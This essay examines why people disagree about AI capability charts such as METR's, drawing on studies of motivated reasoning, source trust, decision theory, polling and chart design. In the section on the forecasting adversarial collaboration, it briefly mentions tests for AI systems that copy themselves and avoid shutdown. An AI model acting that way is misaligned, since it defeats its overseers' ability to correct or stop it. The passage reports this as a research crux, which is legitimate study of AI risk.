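Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that people who predict a bend usually predict it too early. It cites solar power forecasts that repeatedly showed growth levelling off, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising. Ge and colleagues come first in its list of misidentified sigmoids, with a chart showing the next model released after their analysis far above their curve. The criticism of their inflection point is fair, although they had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast. The list is selective because it leaves out trends that people extended for too long, such as the growth rate behind the 4,000-deaths scenario.

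For readers who don't trust any account of the mechanism, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its simplest form, the rule gives a trend that is T years old a T / (T + s) chance of lasting another s years. The post dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it about seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

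That figure depends heavily on the starting date. The faster growth on METR's chart began in 2024, so in early 2026 it was only about two years old, and the same rule gives a 50% chance that it would end within another two years. Someone who expects AI progress of some kind to continue can use the earlier figure, and someone who doubts that tenfold growth a year will last can use the second.

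## What readers already believe, and whom they trust

Anyone who applies Lindy's law to AI progress has to decide when the trend began, and people may pick the date that gives the answer they expected. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence partly by whether they welcome the conclusion. Two unbiased readers can also draw opposite conclusions from one chart if they have different reasons to trust whoever made it. People taught to read data more carefully might be less biased, but they still wouldn't know from that whether a company is honest.

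### Motivated numeracy and its replications

The best-known experiment on motivated reasoning about numbers comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. Some participants saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
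|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

In this trial, 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream made things worse, although the largest number, 223, makes it look effective. Most participants got this kind of question wrong. Those who had scored higher on a short test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, were more likely to answer correctly.

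Other participants saw the same four numbers, now labelled as a comparison of crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the ban appeared to reduce crime in one version and increase it in the other. People were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among less numerate people and about 45 among more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, accepting a first impression when it suits them and doing the arithmetic when it doesn't.

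If that is right, teaching people statistics could make political disagreements worse. The theory seems to fit the skilled chart-makers in the anti-mask Facebook groups. But the evidence that numeracy increases the bias was never strong. The 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true difference could have been very small.

Later studies give the theory little support. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixing their analysis in advance, and found at most weak signs that numeracy makes the bias worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then tested five contentious issues on a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and reported the results in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability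 sample*. Participants did read a table more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for participants' prior beliefs about the issue. But more numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the result suited them.

Political bias in reading data appears to be real, while skill with numbers seems to help rather than harm. But these experiments test whether people misread data, and that mistake is uncommon in public arguments over charts. Hardly anyone in the Utah study of pandemic tweets misread the chart. The disputes over METR's chart are likewise about what the numbers mean, and a biased reader is more likely to look hard for flaws in an unwelcome result than to misread it. That habit is hard to condemn in any single case because the flaws may be real.

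### How expectations change what people see

Expectations can also affect which pattern a reader notices in a chart. In February 2026, Wang, Borland and colleagues reported an experiment on causal priors, which are people's existing beliefs about whether one thing causes another, in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*. To find charts in which a trend and a set of clusters were equally visible, they showed ten people 30 unlabeled scatterplots, asked which pattern stood out more, and kept the nine that split the group evenly.

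The researchers then put different labels on the same points. Some pairs of labels, such as engine horsepower and car price, suggested an obvious cause, while others, such as heart rate and income, suggested none. Sixty people in the United States and Canada each looked at nine of the labelled charts online and wrote down the main thing they noticed. Of the 540 responses, 360 were to charts with at least one plausible cause.

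| Main observation | Plausible cause in the labels | No plausible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Described a trend | 89% | 31% |
| Used explicitly causal language | 34% | under 3% |

When the labeled variables had no plausible causal link, people reported a wider mix of patterns, including clusters, outliers and the range of the values. The labels could also influence people's interpretations more than the chart's layout did. The supposed cause conventionally goes on the horizontal axis. In three charts, the researchers put blood pressure there and alcohol consumption on the vertical axis, but everyone still described drinking as the cause.

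In a second experiment, ten people with some training in statistical charts talked through their reasoning in person. When a pattern matched their expectations, they accepted it and added details from their own knowledge, which Wang and colleagues call contextualization. One person, for instance, suggested that the most expensive cars might be racing cars. When a pattern was unexpected, they tried to explain it away with something outside the chart, such as a missing variable or an unusual sample, which the researchers call rationalization. All ten did both at some point. One wrote "Don't trust it" beside a chart in which students who drank more coffee got better grades.

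Prior beliefs contain information, and a sensible reader uses them, even if doing so is called "rationalization". The relationships in the charts, including the one between coffee drinking and grades, did not reflect the real world, as the researchers told participants at the end. Someone who suspected a strange sample was therefore closer to the truth than someone who accepted the trend.

The study is a limited guide to disputes over AI. Its samples were small, and the researchers chose beliefs that nearly everyone shares, so they did not observe how two camps with opposite beliefs read the same chart. They also deliberately chose ambiguous charts. METR's chart clearly shows a rise, so expectations can more easily affect what readers conclude about questions the data leave open, such as whether the rise will continue.

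### Three readers of the same chart

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed mathematically that two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly and change their beliefs in opposite directions. This can happen when they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, such as the honesty of its source.

Suppose three readers each start out 50% sure that AI capability is rising fast, and then a company publishes a steep capability chart. Bayes' rule gives the effect on each reader's belief:

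odds after the chart = odds before × P(steep chart | claim true) / P(steep chart | claim false)

The fraction is the probability of seeing such a chart if capability is rising fast, divided by the probability of seeing it if capability is not rising fast. Reader A thinks the company mostly reports what it finds. Reader B thinks the company would find a way to publish a steep chart in either case. Reader C thinks companies publish steep charts more often when progress has stalled, because that is when they most need to reassure investors.

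| Reader | Chance of a steep chart if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after a steep chart | Belief after a flat chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 38% | 71% |

For A, the chart is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so even odds become three to one, or 75%. For C, the odds become 50 to 80, or about 38%. Each has applied the rule correctly. More charts of the same kind would widen their disagreement. A second steep chart that gave independent evidence of the same strength would move A to 90% and C to 28%, while B would stay at 50%.

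The last column shows how Reader C would have to respond to a flat chart, assuming that the company must publish either a steep chart or a flat one. If a steep chart makes C doubt rapid progress, a flat one has to make C more confident of it, and C's belief would rise to 71%. A person who becomes more doubtful whichever chart they see isn't reasoning consistently, however good the reasons sound. One way to distinguish distrust from bias is therefore to ask people, before they see a result, what they would conclude from the opposite one.

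Reader C, who counts a steep chart as evidence against rapid progress, also needs a stronger assumption than B does, namely that companies exaggerate more when they have less to show. If companies always exaggerate, their charts are worthless as evidence either way.

A and C might disagree only about whether the company is candid or promotional, while both accept that a candid company behaves as A describes and a promotional one as C describes. A reader who thinks the company is candid with probability q would expect a steep chart with probability 0.5 + 0.4q if capability is rising fast and 0.8 − 0.5q if it isn't. These are equal when q is one third. If q is higher, a steep chart makes the reader more confident that capability is rising fast, and if q is lower, less confident. Two readers who put q at 40% and 25% will therefore move in opposite directions, although they barely disagree about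 the company. An outside check on the company's honesty might help them agree, but more of its own charts won't.

### Reasons to distrust each source

Readers have several reasons to distrust AI results, starting with the developers' own conduct. In December 2024 OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly by citing the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). OpenAI's promise not to train the model on the problems was only verbal.

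Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat that was hidden from readers, but it doesn't show that the company cheated. Their other example is more damaging. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

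Developers also need investors, and evidence of rapid progress is useful for attracting them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment of the company in November 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press said in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the offering could be the largest of its kind ever.

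But a developer can also have reasons to make progress look slower. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

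The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A company close to such a threshold has a motive to choose the lower number. This doesn't prove that Anthropic slanted its public statement, and Brinsa reports that the company thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, the public wording erred on the side of caution, which Reader C would not expect.

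Evaluators depend on the companies in other ways. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both. The blogger Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no powers that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and that many of its employees would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees.

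The terms of the work also vary. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October 2026 review of another part of the August report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved part of its methodology. Even an unused veto matters, because readers of the published reviews can't tell whether a company has blocked others.

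METR's record still gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026 it published a review of an earlier Anthropic report that had concluded the risk was very low (METR, 2026). The review found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that had appeared since. The review shows that METR will criticise a company's reasoning in public. METR's November finding about the threshold is stronger evidence of independence, because in it METR doubted something the company would have preferred to be true.

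Forecasters and critics have interests of their own. Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable, and the AI Futures Project is known mainly for *AI 2027*, so either would be embarrassed to be wrong. The sources are also less independent of one another than they appear. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the October review for METR, had earlier co-written the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project now relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic.

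A result is more convincing when it goes against the interests of whoever publishes it. Ramez Naam's case against METR's chart rests on OpenAI's own account of how often its agents fail to do what its staff ask. Nobody outside the company has audited those figures, but OpenAI had little to gain by making its agents look unreliable.

### How this compares with distrust of health agencies

Critics of health departments suspected them of exaggerating the danger of COVID to justify restrictions. Critics of AI companies are divided, because a powerful AI system is both a good product and a possible threat. Those who think AI is overhyped suspect companies of inflating their results to raise money, while those who fear AI suspect them of hiding how far they have got. The two groups can therefore read the same press release as overstating or understating a company's progress.

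People on both sides were suspicious of pandemic figures too. In January 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that the state health department might have undercounted nursing-home deaths by as much as half. That gave people who wanted stricter measures reason to distrust the department, and opponents of restrictions in Texas had found a real fault in their state's testing data.

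Outsiders could uncover such faults because the pandemic left records in many places. James's office compared the state's figures with the nursing homes' own reports, and statisticians could compare official COVID deaths with total deaths. Anyone with enough money can similarly test a public AI model. But outsiders can't see what happens inside a company's research teams, or how its unreleased models perform, unless the company lets them.

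### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed researchers, but did not try the models themselves. They concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence.

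METR kept the right to say where the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. According to Brinsa, METR also acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The main evidence still visible is a chart of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the visible evidence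 is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the rate.

METR also used private evidence in its overall judgement, but that judgement is not much more precise. The team was not unanimous, and it said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The private evidence seems to have done more to convince METR that there was an acceleration than to establish how large it was.

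A LessWrong user's several redrawings of METR's chart show how much a reader's expectations can matter. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay worried that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly and made a version without them. Before looking at the data, dprkay had expected a large one-off jump with the first Claude Mythos model and a moderate acceleration afterwards. Lines drawn on that assumption also fit the points well, with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one instead of 1.9. METR had argued against a jump without lasting acceleration, but dprkay's version has both a jump and an acceleration. In the end, dprkay guessed that METR was right about the current pace, but that the figure had been nearer 1.5 for much of 2026.

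The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of it, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. In a passage that dprkay quotes, one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears only as "redacted non-AI factor". A reader who doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up can see that someone inside the company offered another explanation but can't find out what it was.

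Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had set a standard that the assessment fails to meet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. She wrote that publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepted that companies would need to redact some information.

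Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling up AI, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster. The argument is convenient for the company, but people who want AI development to slow down have a reason to take it seriously, since publishing methods for faster research could speed up everyone.

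Readers could not see the redacted evidence, so they judged the assessment by how much they already trusted the people who had seen it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could soon kill everyone, took the assessment as confirmation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he reads the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He changed his views only slightly, because people inside the companies had been saying the same thing for months and he had believed them. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for.

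Naam doubts the forecasts of rapid takeoff and relies on published figures. Yet he and Mowshowitz both want Anthropic's evidence disclosed. Naam asks AI companies to compete to publish the most useful data, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

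## Why agreement on the facts can still leave opposite policies

Even if Anthropic published everything that METR saw and every reader believed it, readers could still disagree about what to do. A chart can show a trend or help people estimate how likely a harm is. To choose a policy, people also have to judge how bad the harm would be, what burdens the policy would impose and on whom.

### When a risk is worth acting on

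A simple rule from decision theory combines these judgements. It is worth acting if

p × L > C

where p is the chance of the harm, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of acting, with L and C in the same units. Suppose three people study a chart and agree that p is 5%.

| | Loss (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cost of acting (C) | Choice | Break-even chance (C / L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
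| Ann | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | Act | 2% |
| Ben | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | Don't act | 8% |
| Cara | 2,000 | 100 | 80 | Act | 4% |

Ann, Ben and Cara all apply the rule correctly. Ben gives the downsides of acting four times as much weight as Ann does. Cara agrees with Ben about the downsides but thinks the loss would be twice as bad.

New evidence changes a person's choice only if it moves p past their break-even chance. If another chart raised everyone's estimate from 5% to 7%, all three would be more worried, but none would choose differently. Ben would also act if the estimate rose to 10%. If it fell to 3%, Cara would stop acting, but Ann would continue.

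The rule assumes that acting removes the danger completely. If it removes only a fraction r, the test becomes r × p × L > C. A measure that removes a quarter of the risk is worth 12.5 to Ann, which is less than the 20 it costs her. People who share all their values can therefore disagree about a policy because they expect it to work to different degrees.

### Deaths against schooling, income and liberty

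By the spring of 2020 COVID was already killing people, so p was close to 1, and people were arguing about the other terms. Suppose that closing a town's schools for a month would prevent five deaths and make 10,000 children miss a month of lessons. Two parents can accept both figures and still disagree about whether saving one life is worth 2,000 lost months of school. They also have to decide how to weigh the losses of the young against those of the old, since the people who died of COVID were mostly old. Many of the tweets that the Utah researchers faulted for an "arbitrary threshold" made judgements of this kind.

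Lost income is easier to count, but the same loss hurts a waiter with no savings more than a well-paid office worker. Lost liberty is even harder to measure. Some people treated confinement as one more harm to weigh against deaths. Others thought the state had no right to order healthy people to stay at home, however many deaths that would prevent. No chart of deaths would have changed their minds, and the rule can represent their view only by making C infinite.

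Few of the COVID disputes were about values alone. In October 2020 three scientists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration, which stressed the harm that lockdowns did to schooling and healthcare. It proposed letting people at low risk live normally while society protected the vulnerable. Other scientists replied that month in the John Snow Memorandum that this protection would fail because the virus would spread beyond the young. The two groups weighed the harms of lockdown differently, but they also disagreed on the factual question of whether the alternative would work.

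### Fear and investment from the same line

People who fear AI and people who invest in it can both expect METR's line to stay steep, as the *AI 2027* group and Sequoia do. A supporter of a pause in AI development may take the possible loss, L, to be the death of everyone alive, and the downside of pausing, C, to be mostly a delay of some years in medicines and economic growth. Someone with an illness that AI research might cure has good reason to give that delay more weight.

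An investor could believe that a pause would be better for the world and still have a financial reason to oppose it. Investors keep much of the gain if their company succeeds, but if it helps to cause a disaster, they can lose their stake while most of the harm falls on other people.

AI companies make the same trade-off. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic treats the growing length of tasks that AI models can do as a sign that the technology will become much more capable. It expects AI that builds its own successors to bring "enormous good", but thinks it may also increase the risk that people lose control of it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that safety-minded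 developers should be among the leaders. In the terms of the rule, Anthropic is claiming that r is small when a single company stops, and someone who shares its fears can still reject that claim.

Believing that AI will produce a lot doesn't make people want it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults, who expected AI to speed up the economy but not to create jobs. Their overall sentiment was negative, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100.

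All these people accept that AI is improving fast, but they disagree about policy. Whether someone believes METR's line does not determine which policies they support. Gary Marcus rejects forecasts based on the line, yet he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yann LeCun also doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, but he opposes regulating AI research.

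One way to tell a dispute about the trend from a dispute about policy is to ask both sides what policy they would want if the line stayed steep for two more years, and what they would want if it went flat. If both sides give the same pair of answers, they disagree only about where the line is going, and better evidence could bring them together. If they want different policies even when the line stays steep, better evidence about the trend couldn't resolve their disagreement. Someone who wants the same policy in both cases isn't basing it on the chart.

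### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people disagree about AI's economic effects because they expect different capabilities or because they expect those capabilities to spread differently. The samples were 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees from all departments, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report. One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert.

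The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. They differed about 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
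| Growth of the US economy in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to reason alike about what capable AI would do to jobs. They mainly disagree about how capable it will be and how much time it will save.

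The gap partly reflects who answered. Many Anthropic employees write software, which is among the work AI does best, so both groups could be right even if employees report saving more time in their own jobs. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. Park notes that 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers left these people out. Employees could not choose "don't know". If everyone who was unsure had counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the share of the public expecting one would be 31% to 34%.

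Public expectations may also be changing quickly. When the polling company repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, the figure rose from 39% to 44%, a bigger change than random sampling would usually produce.

Neither group had to say which policies it wanted or how it would weigh growth against lost jobs. The surveys can show that people disagree about where the trend is heading, but not that they would agree on policy if they agreed on the trend.

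### Sceptics and worried experts

People who agree that AI will become very capable may still disagree about whether it will do harm. The p in the rule is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause the harm, multiplied by the chance that it then does. A capability chart is evidence about the first of these chances.

The Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to find out where such disagreements come from. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, and all the worried participants were experts in relevant fields. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

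At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. Disbelief in powerful AI doesn't explain it either, because the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%.

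The worried experts and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen next. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, and the median worried expert gave 40%.

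The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. General progress in AI capabilities was not a strong crux. A more useful question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could do dangerous things such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted to see such behaviour before they believed theoretical arguments about it. A steeper time-horizon chart would therefore have persuaded them less than a test that found dangerous behaviour.

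The study was small, and the institute recruited participants because they disagreed strongly. It also took place two years before METR's chart appeared, so some participants may have since changed their minds about which evidence matters. But it is still a reason not to expect capability charts to settle arguments about extinction.

A large disagreement about the probability of catastrophe doesn't always produce a disagreement about policy. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a 20% chance of it would mean 1.6 billion expected deaths, and a 0.12% chance would still mean about ten million. Either figure could justify an expensive safety programme, if the programme worked. The institute reports that many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high.

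### Whether AI regulation divides people by party

Opinion on masks in the United States became strongly partisan. If opinion on AI has not become as partisan, more readers of capability charts may still be open to evidence. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) calls AI "not a polarized issue", but whether polls show a partisan split depends on the questions asked.

Most Democrats and Republicans support AI rules in general. In May 2026 Fox News found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted to put protecting the public interest first. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails for the industry in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Such questions are easy to agree with because they mention no drawback. But when Gallup asked whether the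 government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans were still in favour. The parties differed more when the drawback was greater. In an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but there was a "clear partisan difference".

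The parties also differ on whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. In the June and July survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had done too little. That 22-point gap is not much smaller than the 31-point gap on masks in July 2020, when a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC found that 89% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans favoured requiring them outside the home. As with AI regulation, majorities of both parties agreed, but a year later most Republicans opposed requiring masks in schools.

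Answers do split by party when questions involve politicians or the government in office. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a summary of Annenberg's spring survey, reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. This 65-point gap was large, but it was the smallest among the survey's eight issues. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The change is probably due in part to a Republican being president.

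Democrats and Republicans lean the same way on which country is ahead in AI, but they disagree about working with other countries to regulate it. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that in each party, more people thought China was ahead than thought the United States was. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

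Some evidence also suggests that expectations about AI currently matter more than party. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. That is a gap of 40 points, while the gap between the parties was 24. The comparison is rough, because only about 90 people expected a very positive impact, and expecting a "negative" impact combines a forecast with a value judgement.

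Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose quickly in both parties between Annenberg's two surveys, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Most respondents answered both surveys, so a change in who took part can't explain the rise. But nothing suggests that capability charts caused it. Meanwhile, the share of all adults who said there was too little regulation barely changed.

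If many people have not yet taken a side on AI, the pandemic studies are a less reliable guide to how they will respond to AI charts. Sevi and colleagues suggested that their COVID charts may have failed to change Canadians' policy views because those views were already firm. An AI chart might have more effect on people who have not thought much about AI. The COVID comparison still fits the smaller group who argue about METR's chart in public, many of whom committed to a position years ago. How everyone else responds depends largely on whether the parties adopt opposing positions on AI, as they did on masks. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the public is still "waiting to see what politicians will do".

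## Experiments on whether better charts and wording narrow disagreement

If many people have not yet taken a side on AI, the design and wording of a capability chart might still influence them. Researchers have tested several ways of improving charts, mostly on other subjects such as refugees, vaccines and drug policy. A better chart may help people understand or remember the data, change what they believe, or bring opposed groups closer together, but a chart that does one of these may not do the others.

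Suppose supporters of a pause in AI development rate the idea 8 out of 10 on average, and opponents rate it 4. If a chart raises both averages by one point, it has persuaded people, but the gap is still four points. To narrow the gap, the chart has to affect the two groups differently. An experiment that reports only the average change across all participants can't show whether the gap narrowed.

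### Titles and annotations

In *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018) showed 104 US adults two charts that each contained evidence for both sides of an argument. One showed that the United States had accepted more Syrian refugees than most of the other countries on the chart, but the fewest relative to its population. The other showed that US defence spending had risen in constant dollars but fallen as a share of the economy. Every title was true but mentioned only one of its chart's two facts.

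Participants later wrote down each chart's main message from memory. About half of the answers were neutral. Of the 101 that supported one side, 77 supported the same side as the title. Yet around 80% of participants described the information as neutral, often because it consisted of statistics. One person gave the title's claim as the chart's main message, then said the title had not been worth remembering.

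The researchers found no significant effect of the titles on attitudes, and in their published counts 54% of the answers on policy did not change. The counts are consistent with a small effect on views about refugees. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the title favourable to refugees moved an average of 0.57 points towards admitting more of them, compared with 0.04 points for people who saw the other title. On the defence budget, the average change was close to zero with either title.

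A year later the same researchers made the mismatch between title and chart more obvious. In *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2019), half of the 200 participants saw charts that greyed out the data the title described, and the other half saw charts that omitted it. Half of the messages participants recalled gave only the general topic, a third matched the title, and 17% matched the chart. Even when the chart contained no data to support the title, 60% of answers called the title appropriate. On the refugee chart, people were more likely to notice bias when the title went against their own views.

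Annotations on a chart can have a similar effect. In a study reported by Georgia Tech, they led people to draw different conclusions from the same charts.

Neutral titles, which seem the obvious remedy, are hard to write. Before their 2018 experiment, Kong and colleagues asked 111 other people to write titles for the two charts. When people were asked for a neutral title, about 30% of the titles they wrote still favoured one side. The writers' opinions explain this only in part, if at all. Among the slanted titles by people who had an opinion, 26 favoured the writer's side and 18 favoured the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

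These experiments show that opposite titles can leave people with opposite memories of the same chart. No participant saw a balanced title, so the experiments don't show that one would reduce disagreement between people with opposite views. The same effect probably applies to METR's chart. Posts headed "AI can now do 27-hour tasks" and "AI still fails at nearly half of 24-hour tasks" would describe the same estimate, but readers would probably remember different things. A title that gave both the success rate and the hours would at least remove that source of disagreement.

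### Asking readers to predict the data

Some newspapers have published charts that ask readers to draw the line they expect before revealing the real one. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, tested whether this helps people remember the data. They showed 378 people data on how ethnic and income groups voted in the 2008 US presidential election, either as charts or as text. Some predicted part of the data before seeing it, some wrote an explanation of the data, some did both, and some only looked at it.

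| What people did with the chart | Reduction in average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predicted the data | 2.3 |
| Explained the data | 3.5 |
| Predicted, then read feedback on their errors | 3.5 |
| Predicted, then explained the difference | 4.1 |

The comparison group, who only looked at the chart, were wrong by about 14 points on average, so these improvements are useful. But the four methods did not differ reliably from one another, and people who explained the data without predicting it did at least as well as people who only predicted. The benefit may come mostly from having to think about the chart. Participants who read the figures as text also remembered them better than the comparison group, by an average of 3.8 points. Where exact numbers matter, writing them out may help as much as any of these exercises.

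Prediction did not help with every dataset. When Kim and colleagues used calorie counts for fast food, which people already knew fairly well, none of the methods improved recall. With unfamiliar results from an experiment on mice, prediction helped only when people also explained the data or got feedback. About three-quarters of the values people recalled after predicting were off in the same direction as their prediction. A sceptic who expects AI progress to have stalled might therefore remember a flatter line than the one on the chart, though the experiment did not test people with strong opinions.

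*Explaining the Gap* did not measure attitudes either. Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda measured them in *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*, using a more contentious subject, the American opioid epidemic. They showed 160 people slides arguing, among other things, that treatment centres don't increase crime and that needle exchanges don't encourage drug use. Half the participants predicted some of the figures before seeing them. Everyone rated 16 statements about addiction and drug policy before and after viewing the slides.

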